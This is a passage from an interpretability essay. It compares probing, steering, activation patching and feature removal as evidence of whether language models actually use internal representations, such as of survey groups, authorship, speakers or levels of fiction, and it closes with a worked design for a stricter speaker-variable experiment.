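The correlation is high if groups that answer alike also have similar activations. Robbani searched 1,089 places in the model for the best match, choosing each place on one part of the data and scoring it on another so that chance matches would not inflate the result. The correlation reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party and for groups defined by education and income, but was at most 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

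Wording could produce such a match, since groups with similar labels may also hold similar opinions. A small text encoder given only the identity words matched the surveys at 0.21 to 0.64. After controlling for wording, one attention head at layer 11 still matched the surveys at 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six kinds of group. For the sixth, race with religion, the match fell to 0.23 and was no longer statistically significant. For education with income, the control roughly halved the match, from 0.67 to 0.35.

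Robbani then replaced the whole identity in the prompt. On average, this reduced the model's error in predicting the new group's real answers by less than 2%. On one question where the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and 50 to 64 differ by 11 points, the prediction moved by 1.7 points.

This is evidence against cue-reading as well as against use of the internal map, because a model that worked out each opinion from the identity words would change its answers when those words changed. On these questions, Mistral-7B seems to make little use of either the words or the map. The result may not hold for longer replies, because Robbani read the answers from the probabilities of the option letters. The map also weakened once the prompt contained a survey question. For education with income, the correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.10, so part of the unused map was barely present when the model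 answered.

Robbani also used patching, copying the output of all 32 heads in a layer from one group's prompt to another's at the token that states the identity. The effect was clearest for race with political ideology, even though the map is rather poor for these groups, with a correlation of 0.30 to 0.41. Patching layer 11 produced 42% of the shift caused by changing the whole prompt. For the two kinds of group with the best maps, no effect survived correction for multiple tests. Six kinds of group are too few to estimate how map quality relates to use, and changing one layer at a time could miss information that the model stores in several layers.

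Patching only the head with the good map even moved predictions for race with religion in the wrong direction. So the best place to read a property can be a bad place to change it. Gilg and colleagues likewise found that probing and steering worked best at different layers.

If a model's internal representations placed pirates close to sailors and far from accountants, that would not show that the model uses this arrangement. Before examining the model's internals, an experimenter should change the speaker in the text and measure how much the answer changes. If it barely changes, there is almost no difference for a patch to transfer. The question about Ana and Ben passes this check because changing the speaker changes the answer from "Lima" to "Oslo". A question about the speaker's view of taxes might not pass, even in the same model.

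### Answers that invert what the model holds

In Robbani's study the answers mostly ignored the information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found answers that ran against it. The study asked six open models, each before and after its training as an assistant, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. It scored probes and answers on the same scale:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts the AUC into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means the model performs at chance, 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a negative value means the model leans towards "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

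| Texts | Probes (median) | Word counts | Answers of the six trained assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | Near the maximum | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | Near the maximum | −0.49 to 0.68 |

A bias towards saying "human" can't explain the negative values. It would lower the preference for "AI" equally for all texts and leave their order unchanged.

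The probes show that the models hold the information, but simple word counts did at least as well, so the results give no evidence that the models represent authorship as such. The cues also differ between kinds of text. In the two Gemma models, a probe trained on newspaper segments ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, with a median d′ of −0.46. A speaker probe trained on novels might fail in the same way on chat logs, and its errors would then be weak evidence about whether the model represents who is speaking.

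Laubrock also located the effect of assistant training by running two versions of the same model on the same prompt and patching activations from one into the other at chosen tokens. In Apertus, which has 32 layers, the original version scored 0.43 on the textbook summaries, and the version after the first stage of assistant training scored −0.04. Patching the original's layer-16 activations into the trained version barely changed its score when done on the text, but raised it to 0.41 when done on the question and answer cue after the text. A second model, OLMo 2, showed the same pattern from about the same depth.

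The two versions may therefore differ in how they use the text when they answer. But by the middle layers, the activations on later tokens already contain information from the text, so the patch shows where the difference is but not which computation produced it. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations on the text also carried part of the difference.

On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", assistant training had the opposite effect. In the original Apertus, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model's answers tended to rank false statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88). After training, the answers also ranked them perfectly.

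A training experiment shows that a model can learn to use information it already held but had not been using, even where that information misleads it. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a small set of ordinary training conversations for OLMo 2. The model's score on the newspaper segments rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 without the judgments, but its score on the chat messages fell to −0.58. Message by message, its answers followed a news probe that Laubrock had fitted to the model before this training (correlation 0.68, against 0.04 after training on random labels).

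When a model wrongly answers "Lima" for Ben, the mistake may likewise come from how it processes the question. To test this, an experimenter with a second version of the model that answers "Oslo" can swap activations between the two, first on the quoted words and then on the question. It also follows that a probe result from a base model is weak evidence of how the assistant built from it will answer.

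### Depth that a model can do without

Neither study bears on levels of fiction. Nested brackets are a closer parallel. In a sequence such as ([{}]), depth is the number of brackets still open, much as level is the number of fictions around a sentence. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer models to predict closing brackets and looked for this depth inside them.

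On harder sets of sequences, a probe's estimates of bracket depth correlated with the true depth at about 0.67, yet deleting the directions it used did not lower the models' accuracy. Hiding the matching open bracket from attention lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while hiding a random earlier token lowered it by about 1 point. The models close a bracket by attending to the one that opened it, without needing a count of how many are open.

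A language model could leave a story in the same way. When the spectator leaves the theatre, the model might attend back to the passage that introduced the play and continue in the world described there. This would let it give the right colour for the sky at any depth without using a level variable. In a swap between levels, its output would depend on which story the sentence belongs to rather than how deeply it is nested.

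Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the depth information in the bracket models helps determine where attention goes in an earlier step. A language model also has many more ways to handle a story than a two-layer network has to handle brackets. Still, the bracket models had a well-defined nesting task and a depth that a probe could read, and the probe alone would have given the wrong account of how they solved the task.

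### What each explanation predicts

*Representation Without Control* (2026) treats sensitivity to a condition, readable activations and causal control as three separate standards. Writing down in advance what each rival explanation predicts for each test helps to combine them.

Suppose a language model reads a text in which Ana, a pilot from Lima, is speaking to Ben, a nurse from Oslo. An experimenter has found activations that differ with the speaker and wants to know what they represent. She uses crossed items, in which the surface cue points to the wrong person. For patching, she takes activations from a text in which the second person, Dora from Rome, is speaking. After steering or patching, she also asks the model for the speaker's job, which she never asked about when looking for the activations.

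| What the activations hold | Probe on crossed items | Steering towards Ben | Patch from Dora's text | Removal | New question about the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue words | Follows the words | "Lima" | "Lima" | "Lima" | "Pilot" |
| Style | Follows the imitated voice | "Lima", in Ben's tone | "Lima" | "Lima", in a plainer tone | "Pilot" |
| Most recent name | Names the listener | "Oslo" | "Oslo" if Dora's name came last | Errors about the speaker and about who was named last | "Nurse" |
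| Idle information about the speaker | Correct | "Lima" | "Lima" | "Lima" | "Pilot" |
| The answer itself | Follows the city | "Oslo", wherever Ben lives | "Rome" | Errors about all cities | "Pilot", or a city |
| A speaker variable in use | Correct | "Oslo" | "Oslo" | Errors about the speaker only | "Nurse" |

The table also applies to levels of fiction if sky colours replace the cities. Feature 4360, which follows requests for fiction, would belong in the row for cue words.

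No column separates all six explanations. A probe on crossed items can't distinguish information the model uses from information it merely holds. Steering, patching and the new question can, but on ordinary texts they give the same results for a speaker variable as for a record of the most recent name. Removal separates the speaker variable from that record only if the experimenter also asks who was named last. A convincing case therefore needs at least one intervention and at least one set of texts in which the speaker isn't the person named most recently.

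The predictions also assume that the experimenter intervenes at the right place. In Prakash and colleagues' stories about drinks, the same patch moved a pointer at middle layers and the answer at later layers, so a single model can appear in two rows of the table.

Steering can also produce the last row's answers by changing which part of the input the model attends to. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) played three audio models recordings of six people speaking in turn and asked what one of the speakers talked about. Unaided, the models described the right person on 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing. Das then made 100 attention heads favour one person's stretch of the recording, and the models described that person on 91% to 99% of trials. Heads chosen with a text-only model worked nearly as well, at 81% to 95%. The models evidently have parts that can follow one speaker among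 several. But the edit determined where those heads attended, so its success doesn't show that the models store who is speaking. Steering from Ana to Ben might likewise work by making a model attend to the sentence about Ben again.

A removal can miss information that the model does use if a probe alone guides it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. They then removed equally large sets of features while the model judged statements as true or false:

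| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the model's answer | 13% to 27% |
| Important to the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown. The features that mattered only to the probe shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared features did, but changed far fewer answers. An experimenter who removed only the features that her speaker probe weighted most could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the speaker information.

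### Comparisons that are too easy to beat

Comparison with a random direction can be too weak a test, as some of the steering experiments showed. Eftekharizadeh (*What Would Falsify It?*, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong option. The models often chose that option, and Eftekharizadeh examined whether their later explanations depended on which option the hint had named. In one model, a direction predicted the hint with R² = 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction.

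Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that said which hint each question had. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. If the original effect is 1, then

specific effect = 1 − (0.61 to 0.76) = 0.24 to 0.39

so most of it had nothing to do with the hint.

A very large effect is no safer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying a whole activation with copying only a direction that a training procedure had selected. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up:

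effect of the whole ≈ effect of the chosen part + effect of the rest

If copying the whole activation raises the model's preference for "Oslo" by 2 units and copying a learned direction raises it by 3, the rest of the activation must lower it by about 1. The direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part that lowers the preference, not because it is a purer record of the speaker. In one test on film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match a target effect instead of maximizing the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore use the whole activation as the reference, since copying it involves no training.

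*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends repeating a probing analysis on the same network with random weights. If a speaker probe is just as accurate on the random network, its accuracy doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

### Two hundred invented pairs

Suppose an experimenter swaps whole activations on the quoted words in 200 pairs of texts like those about Ana and Dora, where the speaker's name is the only one in the tag before the quotation. In 200 other pairs, she swaps activations between a sentence set in a novel and one set in a play inside another novel, and asks for the colour of the sky. The model answers all the texts correctly before patching. As a random comparison, she copies in activations from unrelated sentences. All these numbers are invented:

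| Invented result | Between speakers | Between levels |
|---|---|---|
| Recombined answer ("Oslo" or "red") | 162 (81%) | 8 (4%) |
| Base text's own answer | 27 | 183 |
| Source text's answer | 4 | 3 |
| Other answers | 7 | 6 |
| Recombined answers under random patches | 6 (3%) | 6 (3%) |

For 162 successes in 200 independent pairs, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about 75% to 86%. The pairs may not be independent, however. If she made them from 20 stories with ten variants each, a story that suits the patch would produce ten successes at once. With a correlation of 0.3 between variants, the 200 pairs would carry about as much information as

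200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 54

independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 69% to 89%. That wouldn't matter much here, but it can decide a smaller effect. In the patching experiment by Robbani, four of the six kinds of group had a significant best layer when 240 questions counted as independent. None did when the 12 pairs of groups behind those questions were the unit.

The 81% figure rules out several explanations for the speaker result. The patch did not copy the answer, because only four replies gave the source's city. If the patch had carried only style, information the model doesn't use, or a record of the cue words, the model would have answered "Lima". General damage is also unlikely, since random patches rarely produced "Oslo", but one set of random patches is weak evidence for that. Das drew five random sets of attention heads for each of two models, and accuracy varied across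 the sets by 64 percentage points in one model and 2.5 in the other. The experimenter should report several random sets and add the control in which the first person speaks.

The activations may only record the most recent name, which in these texts is always the speaker's. They may also point to the second city in a list, because the second person's city always comes second. The strongest conclusion is therefore that, in this model and on texts of this form, the activations on the quoted words carry information that selects one of the two people or their cities, and changing that information changes which city the model outputs. The results don't show that this information is about speaking, or that the model would fail without it.

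The result for levels supports a much weaker statement. The patch produced eight recombined answers and random patches produced six, so the experiment found no sign that the patch transferred depth. Eftekharizadeh allows only the verdict "not established" for a failure like this. The experimenter may have patched the wrong tokens or layers. The language model may, like the bracket models, attend back to the passage that opened the story. It may also identify the story in a way that doesn't carry over to another text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways a model can find an item mentioned earlier in a text: by the position of the item's group, by another member of the group, or by a pointer to the item itself. The pointer fails if the item is missing from the text that receives the patch, and in this experiment that text never mentions the source's "pink" sky.

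The different outcomes in the two columns are some evidence that, at this layer, the quoted words and the sentence in the novel don't carry a single label for the whole frame, covering both speaker and level. If they did, both swaps should have worked there, though the sky questions may simply be harder.

### The experiment to add

One further failed swap would not show that the model lacks a level variable, so the most useful single addition is a stricter test of the speaker result. It should combine crossed items with a new kind of question. The base text could be:

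*Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Oslo. The nurse is Ben and the pilot is Ana. Ana said to Ben, "I am going home now."*

The source is a play script with other people. It introduces Carl first and Dora second. In one version, Dora says the same line to Carl, and in the other, Carl says it to Dora. Both versions name the speaker before the listener, so the listener's name is the last one before the line. The experimenter patches the words of the line as before, but asks for the speaker's job.

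| What the patch transfers | Dora speaks to Carl | Carl speaks to Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pilot | Pilot |
| The place of the most recent name | Pilot | Nurse |
| The speaker's position in a list, applied to the jobs | Pilot | Nurse |
| Damage that makes "pilot" less likely | Nurse | Nurse |
| Which person is speaking | Nurse | Pilot |

Only a record of the speaker predicts "nurse" in the first version and "pilot" in the second. If most answers followed that pattern, the experimenter could say that the model uses a speaker variable, at least for two people in a conversation, and that scripts and prose lead to the same state. If most answers were "pilot" in the first version and "nurse" in the second, the 162 recombined answers would probably have come from tracking names or list positions.
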